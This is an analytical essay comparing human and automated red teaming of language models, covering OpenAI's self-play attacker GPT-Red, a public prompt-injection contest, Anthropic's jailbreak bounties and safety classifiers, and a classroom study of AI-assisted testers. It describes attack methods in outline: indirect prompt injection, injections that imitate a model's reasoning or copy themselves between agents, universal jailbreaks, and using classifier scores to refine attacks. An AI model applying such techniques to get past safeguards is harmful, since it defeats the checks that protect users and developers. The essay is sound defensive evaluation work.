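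The answer would be rough. Even if the 187 pairs divided equally between the two orders, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, and excluding some pairs would widen it. The users also chose their own order, a problem that only random assignment would remove. But the analysis would at least compare the two orders, which the published averages do not.

### One flag per challenge

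Even a perfect analysis of the timestamps would not measure how severe the flaws are. According to Dreadnode's documentation, a user completes a challenge by capturing the flag. Someone who finds three ways to reach it gets the same credit as someone who finds one, and finding a dangerous flaw that doesn't lead to the flag earns no credit.

The fixed goal probably favours automation as well. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* considered automated tools unable to decide what to look for, but on Crucible the challenge's designer has already decided that. A program can also check whether a response contains the flag, so it can try hundreds of variations without anyone reading the results. In one automated session on popcorn, the flag appeared on the 614th attempt, and few people would have made that many attempts by hand.

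A contest at DEF CON in August 2024 instead let competitors use Crucible to submit reports about flaws in a language model, which a panel of judges assessed. The aim was to show that the model behaved worse than suggested by its model card, a published description of its abilities and limits.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* is an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. The winner's first report was conventional and used a disguised request to draw out dangerous information. The winning report showed that the model would give legal advice and invent the contents of laws that didn't exist. This made the model unsuitable for a class of uses, and the organisers added a warning to the model card.

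The winner had started with eight prompts, and the judges asked for twenty. A program could easily have written twelve more of the same kind. Choosing legal advice as the topic took some thought about where a model's mistakes would hurt people, and a contest with a fixed flag would not have rewarded that thought.

The Crucible results are also old. Users attacked the models in 2024 and early 2025, and most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were well behind the best models by the end of that period. Automated attackers have changed too. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an AI agent, sometimes steered by a researcher, extracted planted secrets from 296 of 363 models.

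In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dreadnode nevertheless cited the 69.5% and 47.6% figures as a reason to automate red teaming with AI agents. It acknowledged that it had not formally compared its agent's choice of attacks with that of human experts, which would take a controlled experiment.

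## OpenAI's GPT-Red compared with human attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI published a more direct comparison than the Crucible records allow. Human attackers and GPT‑Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, tried to break the same model in the same scenarios, and GPT‑Red succeeded far more often.

This is the strongest published case for starting with automation, and OpenAI already does so against prompt injection. It used GPT-Red attacks to train GPT-5.6, before any outside tester could have examined the finished model. Two years earlier, the company had described a broadly human-first approach.

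GPT‑Red mostly practises prompt injection, both indirect (planted in something an agent reads) and direct (typed into the conversation to override the developer's instructions).

### How self-play works

A developer can train a model to resist attacks by rewarding it for ignoring malicious text. But collections of human attacks are small, and OpenAI argues that a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Self-play keeps producing new attacks because the attacker and the defenders it targets train at the same time.

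GPT‑Red started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender and a harmful goal. The task might be to find a document in a company's files, and the goal to make the defender send private data to an outsider. The program also chooses the one place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It can do this many times, but only the version it finally submits counts.
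3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An attacker that changes something a real outsider could not reach earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. The program adjusts both models to favour whatever earned them rewards.

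The validity check stops the attacker from winning by cheating, for instance by rewriting the search tool instead of a page the tool found. Rewarding defenders for finishing the task also matters, because a defender that refused to do anything would be very hard to attack.

OpenAI had already trained an earlier attacker with reinforcement learning, arguing that this resembles how human attackers adapt. In self-play, the defenders adapt too. The attacker's success rate rises when it discovers an approach, falls as the defender learns to resist it, and rises again when the attacker finds another. The attacks began as crude attempts to override instructions and later included more elaborate ones, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

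### Why several defenders keep the attacks varied

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Beutel and colleagues had addressed this problem by changing the reward, but OpenAI got variety by changing the attacker's opponents.

Suppose an attacker meets nine defenders equally often, and each has a different weakness. A trick that works on only one of them earns a reward in about 11% of rounds. To do better, the attacker has to probe each defender to find what works on it.

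OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders that did not learn. It then took the attacks that had beaten each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders, though some may have failed by chance.

### The 2025 competition

The human results come from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with several AI developers and government institutes as partners. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

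The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The target was an agent with tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare in 18, a coding agent in 15, and an agent that operated a computer through the screen in 8. Each scenario fixed the user's request, where the attack would go, and the harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide that action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

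Competitors could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so they had access to the target, as GPT‑Red did. But GPT‑Red's query tool can also return the graders' feedback and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Competitors did not know which company's model they were attacking, because the organisers hid the names.

The human attackers varied greatly in skill and commitment. The 50 busiest accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person used a single template, with only small changes, to write 63 successful attacks on nine models across 21 scenarios. These attacks arguably all exploit the same flaw.

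### What the 84% and the 13% count

The success rates of 84% for GPT‑Red and 13% for people come from OpenAI's recreation of the contest on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The contest's own data rule out the natural reading of the 13% figure, that no competitor succeeded in the other 87% of scenarios.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. The saved set includes 109 that beat GPT-5.1. Since

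$$\frac{109}{9} \approx 12.1,$$

people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. That would be 32% even if GPT-5.1 had faced all 41, and it faced fewer, because it joined only for the second of the two main waves. Those waves had 37 scenarios between them. If they were equal in size, 13 scenarios would be about 70% of the second wave.

The 13% can't be the contest's ordinary success rate either. That rate is successes divided by attempts, and it was only 8.5% for even the most vulnerable of the 13 models. In its technical paper, OpenAI describes the results as average attack success rates, so the 13% is probably an average over some collection of human attacks. It might cover only the attacks that people submitted for judging. It might also include attacks written against other models, which would understate how well people do because they couldn't adapt those attacks to GPT-5.1.

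The ambiguity matters much less for GPT‑Red. Let $r_i$ be its success rate in scenario $i$, and let there be $N$ scenarios. No rate can be higher than 1, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \;\le\; \text{the share of scenarios with at least one success}.$$

GPT‑Red must have broken at least 84% of the scenarios at least once, whether the 84% figure is its average success rate across scenarios or the share of scenarios it broke.

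A like-for-like comparison would therefore compare at least 84% for GPT‑Red with at least 32%, and perhaps 70% or more, for the crowd. GPT‑Red still looks impressive, since it is one system and the crowd had hundreds of members. But the two may be much closer in what they broke than the figures of 84% and 13% suggest.

GPT‑Red broke 84% of the scenarios, so people could have broken at most another 16%. People may still have found different flaws in the scenarios that both broke, but counting broken scenarios would not reveal them.

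### Access, number of tries and training

Unlike a model that simply writes an attack, GPT‑Red could query the target and try many times, and it had been trained for the task. OpenAI's other experiments help separate the effects of these advantages.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without queries, against people | The attacker; people could query the target | About equal |
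| GPT-5.5 with queries, against GPT-5.5 without | Access, and the extra tries it allows | Much better with queries |
| Queries that build on each other, against the same number of independent ones | Whether the attacker can learn from earlier tries | Better when they build on each other |
| GPT‑Red against GPT-5.5, with equal numbers of queries | Training | GPT‑Red better |

Access made a large difference without any special training. It gives an attacker more tries and makes later tries better, as OpenAI found in a separate experiment on direct injections with a different attacking model. For example, a hypothetical attacker that makes 20 independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 33% of the time. If it learned enough from each failure to raise the chance by one percentage point on the next try, it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

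GPT‑Red's training also helped. OpenAI found that GPT‑Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries and also tended to make more queries, so the headline result reflects both better attacks and more tries. In another test, the two models attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT‑Red went on to solve harder ones. A developer without GPT‑Red may therefore be able to find the easier flaws about as well by using an ordinary strong model with access to the target.

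Some of GPT‑Red's advantage may come from familiarity with the target model. The contest's scenarios were new to it, but it had practised against a range of OpenAI's earlier models. If GPT-5.1 was among them, or closely resembled them, GPT‑Red had a great deal of experience that the human competitors lacked. A developer would want its in-house attacker to have this experience, but it makes the result weaker evidence that machines are more inventive than people.

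Their resources were also very unequal. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT‑Red as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model, while the competitors shared $40,000.

### What people had already decided

As on Crucible, people had already chosen the goals. They had also written the scenarios and decided where the attacks could be placed, so the comparison covers only the last part of the work, writing text that achieves a given goal in a given place. OpenAI similarly cautions that GPT‑Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider.

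OpenAI also ran a more realistic test on an AI agent that operated a vending machine in its office. GPT‑Red got a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three objectives. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine, using impersonation. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live product, but people had again chosen the objectives.

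GPT‑Red also had less training in some areas, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, attacks hidden in images, and attempts to draw out content that the model's policies forbid. So the case for starting with automation is weaker in those areas.

It is less clear whether GPT‑Red can discover a new class of attack. OpenAI credits an early version with finding attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and reports that these succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But people used the same general technique in the 2025 contest, where Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified, at 4.3%. The two rates aren't comparable, because the contest figure includes every failed draft, while OpenAI tested attacks from a training run that had specialised in the technique. The early version may have found a much stronger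 form of a technique that people were already using.

### From a successful attack to the next model

GPT‑Red's findings need almost none of the work OpenAI did to turn GPT-4o's voice imitation into an automated test, because the goal and the grader exist before the attack. A successful attack can therefore go straight into another model's training.

The same arrangement limits what GPT‑Red can find. An attacker like this would have received no reward for making GPT-4o copy a user's voice unless someone had already set that as a goal.

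OpenAI kept some attacks out of GPT-5.6's training so it could test the model on them. For one set, it ran each attack several times against a defender, ranked the attacks by how often they worked, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. This makes the test harder to pass by memorising, because the model must generalise from weaker attacks to stronger ones it has not seen. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of the coding-agent tasks. On these held-back attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6's average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

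The ranking does not factor in severity. A developer could add a severity grade to the method so that the test always included the most harmful attacks.

In one case, people took a discovery from GPT‑Red and used it to direct automated attackers. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 with GPT‑Red, OpenAI found prompt injections that copy themselves. An agent that reads one puts a copy into its own emails or files, where another agent may read it. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure, OpenAI made self-copying an explicit goal for its automated attackers, which then produced examples that spread through email and files. OpenAI will train future models against these examples. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations.

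This is a good example of what people can add after an automated search. Someone had to see that an injection that spreads is worse than one that stops at its first victim, and make spreading a goal. Researchers had already described self-spreading attacks on AI agents in 2024.

### What happened to the old human attacks

OpenAI also reran a set of human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6. The model resisted all of them, and the one recorded success was a grading mistake. This result is more relevant to how human findings should be reused than to whether they are still useful.

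Saved attacks quickly become less effective. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models a short time later, many failed, including as many as half of those on the GPT and Claude models.

Most of the attacks in the contest's saved set had beaten weak models. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. When the researchers reran the set, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of it. If OpenAI used a similar mix, a good model could have come close to a perfect score before GPT‑Red existed.

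The few attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer with limited time to turn human findings into tests should probably start with the attacks that beat the strongest model available.

The attacks people wrote for the contest no longer exposed any flaws in GPT-5.6, but the situations and goals they invented were still useful. When GPT‑Red wrote new attacks for those scenarios, it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. When people start the red teaming and then hand it over to automation, it therefore seems better to pass on the goal and setting along with each attack, so that automation can write new attacks as the model changes. OpenAI found GPT‑Red easy to steer with examples or general guidance, but did not measure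 how many more flaws GPT‑Red found with human ideas than without them.

The low rate against GPT-5.6 may also not hold for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks and so is best prepared for those. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries would be missing from both the training and the test. This is a strong reason to bring in people after the automated stage, and to choose people who approach the problem differently from GPT-Red.

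### How far the result reversed earlier ones

Earlier comparisons had favoured people. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* found that experienced people who could hold long conversations with a model outdid six automated attackers, though it urged caution because the two sides worked under different conditions. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that people collectively succeeded in all of a selected group of cases, compared with 69% for an automated search.

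Automated attackers improved greatly after that. GPT-5.5 could roughly match the human average with a single attack and no access to the target, and training and access took GPT‑Red well past that average. But part of the reversal comes from a change in how researchers counted. The 100% figure from October 2025 counts a success for people if anyone in the group managed it, and OpenAI's 13% cannot have been calculated that way. There is strong evidence that GPT‑Red beats the average human attack on these scenarios, but much weaker evidence that it finds more than a large crowd does.

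Developers still recruit human testers. OpenAI plans to continue human and outside testing alongside GPT‑Red, which it keeps for internal use. Gray Swan repeated its contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a new public bug bounty for prompt injection.

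Contests like these could measure how often people succeed with fresh attacks on a model that has already trained against GPT‑Red, a figure that OpenAI's comparison lacks. If only some competitors received a list of the flaws GPT‑Red had found, the contest would also show whether the list helps people find new flaws or keeps them focused on the old ones.

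## Anthropic's bug bounties and its automated attacker

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a safeguard meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In October 2026, the company reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human attacks on later versions of the same kind of safeguard. Few developers have published such a continuous record of moving from human to automated red teaming.

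The safeguard consists of classifiers that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

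### The public challenge

Anthropic ran the challenge from 3 to 10 February with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws). Participants had to get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions, one after another. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

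Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many questions. It paid $55,000 to four teams. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was close to universal, and two used several separate attacks.

Anthropic offers the larger prize for attacks that work on nearly all of the questions because they are much more dangerous than attacks that work on only one. It expects that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

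Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the questions were about chemical weapons and that the successful attackers needed an average of about 50 hours, and at least 33 each. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. The report also gives 339 as the number of people who got past the first question, whereas HackerOne gives it as the number who took part. If Anthropic is right, more than 339 people took part, and the share who finished was lower than four in 339.

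People had help from an automated grader, which scored their answers and gave them feedback. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. The grader awarded points for details that an unguarded model often includes. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbreaks that passed averaged between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's score. On the remaining question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model.

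Anthropic took this as evidence that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse. But it acknowledged that people moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so the scores don't show how good an attack they could have built. The same problem could affect any comparison between people who stop at a pass mark and a machine that keeps improving its attack.

### Turning the attacks into tests

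By May 2025 Anthropic had newer classifiers to test before release, so it ran an invitation-only bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Its earlier programme had offered up to $15,000.

The automated tests relied heavily on what people had already found. One used attacks from an earlier bounty that had drawn answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%, about a three-quarters cut in failures. This was human-first testing, and like any test built from old attacks, it may not show how well the classifiers handle new ones. Anthropic warned that its production classifiers might be less robust than the ones people had tested most heavily, because the production versions were smaller and meant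 to block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on the handover from human to automated red teaming. It split about 16,000 prompts from human red teaming into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on attacks from the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Dividing the attacks by date was a good choice, because a developer has to defend against future attacks using the reports it already has. The result suggests that most later attacks resembled earlier ones, so automation could cover them by expanding the early reports. It doesn't show whether the few attacks that still worked were minor or the most dangerous in the set. The defence also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

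### What government testers gained from better access

Bounty hunters see roughly what an ordinary user sees. Anthropic gave much more access to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies, then called UK AISI and US AISI, had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits several kinds of access, including access to the classifier's score for each attempt, with helping testers find more complex flaws. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.5, and two attempts score 0.98 and 0.55. Both are blocked, but only a tester who can see the scores knows that the second nearly worked and is the one to build on. The scores should help automated attackers even more than people,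 because an automated attacker can try many small changes and keep the ones that lower the score.

The testers also received several versions of the system, from unprotected to fully guarded. They could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones, and they could see how much detail a jailbreak lost by comparing its answers with the unprotected model's. Anthropic shared its documentation, including a record of known vulnerabilities, so that the testers would not search "blindly", though the record could also have kept their attention on old problems.

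Repeated access let the testers learn the system over months, with daily contact during critical periods. One universal jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it.

The government testers also built an automated system, which refined a less effective jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. Anthropic did not say where the original jailbreak came from or how much each kind of access contributed. But the case shows that an automated attacker can succeed against these classifiers when it starts from an existing attack.

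### The 24 comparisons

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method that could match or exceed the "collective abilities" of all its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It expected to need this because future attackers might include state-backed teams more capable than any it could simulate with bounties. Anthropic later archived the goal in *Previous goals* (2026).

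Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October that it had met the goal ahead of its January 2027 deadline. The comparison used bounties that Anthropic had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. There were eight questions and three generations of classifiers, so

$$8 \times 3 = 24 \text{ comparisons}.$$

In each comparison, Anthropic tested its automated system against the best human submission for the same question and generation. The automated system won 23 comparisons and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

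This is a harder test than OpenAI's test of GPT‑Red, where the human figure was probably an average. Here, one excellent submission from anyone in the crowd would have beaten the automated attacker on a question.

It is also much easier to interpret than the results Anthropic gave for its cybersecurity safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that about 1,000 hours of bounty work had produced no universal jailbreaks and two task-specific ones, while internal automation had a success rate of 5.4%. Those results use different measures on different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether people or automation did better.

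The 24 comparisons are not independent, however. An attack that works on one question may work on the other seven, and one that beats one generation of classifiers may beat the next. A single very good universal jailbreak could conceivably have won nearly all of the comparisons.

The time difference is smaller than it looks, because "weeks to months" is calendar time, which includes sleep, other jobs and waiting for feedback. The successful attackers in the 2025 challenge averaged about 50 hours of actual work, close to the automated attacker's 24 to 48 hours, though the humans and the automated attacker faced different classifiers. The automated attacker may also have run many attacks in parallel. Anthropic has not said how many attempts the automated attacker made, what they cost, or whether it had classifier scores that the bounty hunters lacked.

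Calendar time still matters to a developer waiting to release something. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it generally ran a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to the classifiers, so a two-day test could remove a long delay. Anthropic also admitted in the report that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than hoped. Finding jailbreaks faster won't speed up the fixes, and could lengthen the queue of jailbreaks waiting for them.

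### How close the test came to severity

Anthropic's stated test was whether the automated findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings. This comes closer to measuring severity than a success rate does, because many trivial successes would not be substantial.

But Anthropic made the judgment itself and hasn't published how it scored the 24 comparisons. It may have scored them by the amount of dangerous detail in each answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, used a similar standard after more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. An attack met that standard if it drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

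An attacker can also win the most questions without finding the most dangerous attack. Suppose a bounty hunter has one universal jailbreak that draws out 60% of an unguarded model's detail on each of the eight questions. The automated attacker has eight separate attacks, each of which draws out 70% on a different question and fails on the rest. The automated attacker wins 8–0, but the bounty hunter's jailbreak is probably more dangerous, because it would probably also work on a ninth question.

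The comparisons don't count distinct flaws either, so they give neither $|H|$ nor $|A|$. If people had exposed five separate weaknesses and the machine only one, the machine could still have won every comparison by exploiting its one weakness more fully. The difference between $|H|$ and $|A|$ may be smaller than the number of reports suggests, since Anthropic found that many of its known jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses.

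How easily outsiders could find an attack also matters. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it drafted a scale for cybersecurity. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Discoverability scores range from zero for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to full marks for one that is already public.

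On a scale like this, a human submission could be more severe than a machine's even if it drew out less detail. If several bounty hunters found the same attack independently, criminals could probably find it too. An attack that only Anthropic's internal system can find is less urgent, at least until outsiders have equally good automation. So Anthropic can use the bounties to learn what people outside the company are able to find, which it can't learn from a stronger automated attacker.

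### Whether the machine had seen the human attacks

Anthropic has not said whether its automated system had access to the bounty submissions. The system could have used them as seeds or been trained on them, or the engineers who built it may have read them. Anthropic promised a more detailed blog post but had apparently not published one by early December 2026.

If the system worked without the submissions, automation alone matched or beat the best of a large group of people on every question. That would be strong evidence that automation can replace people in the specific job of finding attacks that get fixed questions past a known type of classifier. It would also favour automation-first testing of new classifiers.

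If the system did have the submissions, the result is much less surprising. It could have tied nearly every comparison by repeating the best human attack, if that attack still worked. The 23 wins would then show how much automation can improve on human attacks. That would be a success for human-first testing, and the 24 to 48 hours would leave out the months of human work that came before. Anthropic could not safely end the bounties on this evidence, because the system would lose its source of the ideas that made it so good.

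The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's automated attacker drew on the bounty submissions. Anthropic had reused bounty attacks in its automated tests in 2025, and the government testers' system had started from an existing jailbreak. The bounties also closed more than three weeks before Anthropic declared the goal complete, which left time to use the submissions. But the goal was to compare internal findings with bounty findings, which would make little sense if the automated attacker had mostly copied the bounty hunters. The single tie doesn't help, since both sides may have reached the maximum score, or the automated attacker may have failed to improve on a human attack it already had.

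Even a system that received no submissions used the bounty's questions, so its targets were already chosen. GPT‑Red had the same advantage.

Anthropic could probably settle the question by running its automated attacker against the same three generations of classifiers with and without the bounty submissions as seeds. In separate work, it has studied the value of human ideas as seeds.

### A gap that neither kind of attacker was looking for

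While people and machines were trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers, the classifiers were off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

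Nobody needed a jailbreak there, so attacking the classifiers could not have revealed the problem. Anthropic had an automated check that sent identical prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to make sure all three blocked the same content. The check did not cover the feedback platforms, which Anthropic had not considered a risk. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

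To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had a model read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This kind of triage makes it possible to review 133 million exchanges, but it depends on the model flagging the right ones. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help show what the model missed.

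## A classroom experiment with AI-assisted testers

OpenAI and Anthropic compared people with automated attackers, whereas the classroom study by Park and colleagues gave people AI helpers. In February 2026, 71 students from one university course each tested the shopping assistant for 12 minutes with the helpers and 12 minutes without. Thirty-five began unaided and 36 began with help, so the data also allow a rough test of whether the order matters.

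Most of the students had never done any red teaming. The researchers showed them the interface, the types of failure to look for and one or two sample attacks, then asked them to find as many failures as they could. The assistant the students attacked was a Gemini 2.5 model with brief instructions to be helpful and prioritise customer satisfaction. The instructions didn't mention safety, so a real shop's assistant would probably have been harder to break.

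### The three helpers

The Scenario Generator suggested probes, which are messages meant to make the assistant fail. When a student picked a product, an imaginary shopper and a type of failure, the generator offered three probes, each with the name of its strategy and a reason for trying it. The student could send one unchanged, edit it, ask for more or ignore them all.

When the student ended a conversation, the Detector classified whether the assistant had failed. It also classified any failure as one of eight types, such as unsafe advice, bias or invented facts, and rated the risk from Low to Critical. The Report Generator then drafted a report of three or four sentences from the conversation and the Detector's verdict. The student could change the text, verdict, failure type and severity before submitting the report.

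Students therefore had the final say throughout, but the Scenario Generator gave them material to work with, while the other two helpers gave them conclusions to approve. All three helpers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same model family as the shopping assistant, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

### More successes, but no new categories

| Measure | Without help | With help |
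|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 of 71 | 32 of 71 |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Different combinations of the three | 3.2 | 4.1 |

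The gain was large but uneven. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, and six had a lower one. The other 35, about half the class, found nothing in either session.

Students also searched more broadly with help, mostly because they sent more probes. The number of probes rose by 25% and the number of different combinations each student tried rose by about 28%, so a probe was about as likely to cover a new combination with help as without it.

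As a group, the students reached every strategy and every type of failure in both conditions, but the helpers spread the strategies among more people. The median strategy had 10 users without help and 21.5 with it. Claiming professional credentials and asking for private data, which only two students tried unaided, each had at least four users in the assisted session. A developer with 71 testers might gain little from this, since someone would have tried each strategy anyway, but a team of three or four could gain much more.

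These categories are also too coarse to show whether help led testers to find new flaws. The researchers wrote the eight failure types in advance, and a language model later sorted every probe into one of them, so it would have put a new kind of failure under an existing heading. The study did not count distinct flaws within each type.

### Who decided that a probe had worked

After the sessions, another language model, GPT-5.2, read each student's reflections and final report and extracted the student's own verdict on the assistant's answer. GPT-5.2 was instructed not to assess the answer itself, and no independent judge read the assistant's answers.

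This is a reasonable way to record what testers believe, but in the assisted session it is often unclear whose belief it recorded. Of the 160 reports that students submitted with the Report Generator available, 150 were unedited. The generator had written those drafts from the Detector's verdict, so GPT-5.2 may often have extracted the "student's" conclusion from text that no student wrote and that some had barely read. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it" when working with AI. Assisted reports were longer, with a median of 52 words against 16, but length doesn't measure how carefully anyone had checked them.

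The 51 successes can't be attributed to the Detector alone. It flagged 275 of the 310 assisted probes (89%), and even if all 51 successes were among those, the other 224 flagged probes did not count as successes. Yet students kept the type of failure the Detector had assigned on 264 of the 275, which suggests that they accepted most of its flags.

Park and colleagues do not reconcile these figures. The Detector may have raised mostly false alarms, with students leaving its labels in place while concluding that the assistant had behaved well. Some students did complain that it flagged harmless conversations. If most flags were false, a developer who received the Detector's raw output would have to sort through more than five flags for each real failure. Alternatively, the success count may have missed many failures that students had accepted, in which case the true success rate with help was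 much higher than 16.5%.

Independent, blinded judges could settle this by reading all 558 exchanges. Until then, the safest conclusion is that helpers led students to report many more failures. Some of the increase is probably real, because students also described probes they would not have thought of themselves.

### Inflated severity ratings

Students rated 43% of assisted probes (133 of 310) and 14% of unassisted ones (35 of 248) High or Critical. But only 51 assisted probes succeeded, so at least 82 of the 133 High or Critical ratings went to probes that failed by the study's own measure. The same is true of at least 24 of the 35 such ratings for unassisted probes. Many students seem to have rated how bad the outcome would have been if the probe had worked, or how dangerous the topic was, rather than the harm in what the assistant actually wrote.

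This suggests that part of the increase arose simply because the helpers steered students towards dangerous topics. One optional tool suggested products to ask about, and its instructions required each one to be "high-stakes enough" for a bad recommendation to cause real harm. A student who asks about industrial solvents will probably give higher ratings than one who asks about shampoo, even if the assistant handles both questions well.

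The other likely explanation is anchoring. On the probes that the Detector flagged, students' severity ratings matched its risk level 81% of the time. They did use some judgment, since they disagreed with its risk level 53 times and with its failure type only 11 times. But the agreement alone doesn't show that the Detector influenced them, because two careful people might also agree 81% of the time, and nobody recorded the students' own ratings before they saw the Detector's.

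Experiments on other tasks make influence more plausible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme. Some saw a language model's suggested labels and others saw none. People who saw the suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed. The model's score rose when the researchers graded it against those labels, because they partly reflected its own suggestions. The people who saw suggestions were also more confident but no faster.

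Time pressure may make this worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated a quantity from pathology images, first alone and then with AI advice. They moved towards the advice whether it improved or worsened their estimates, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. The students were also under some time pressure, with 12 minutes to find, judge and report as many failures as possible.

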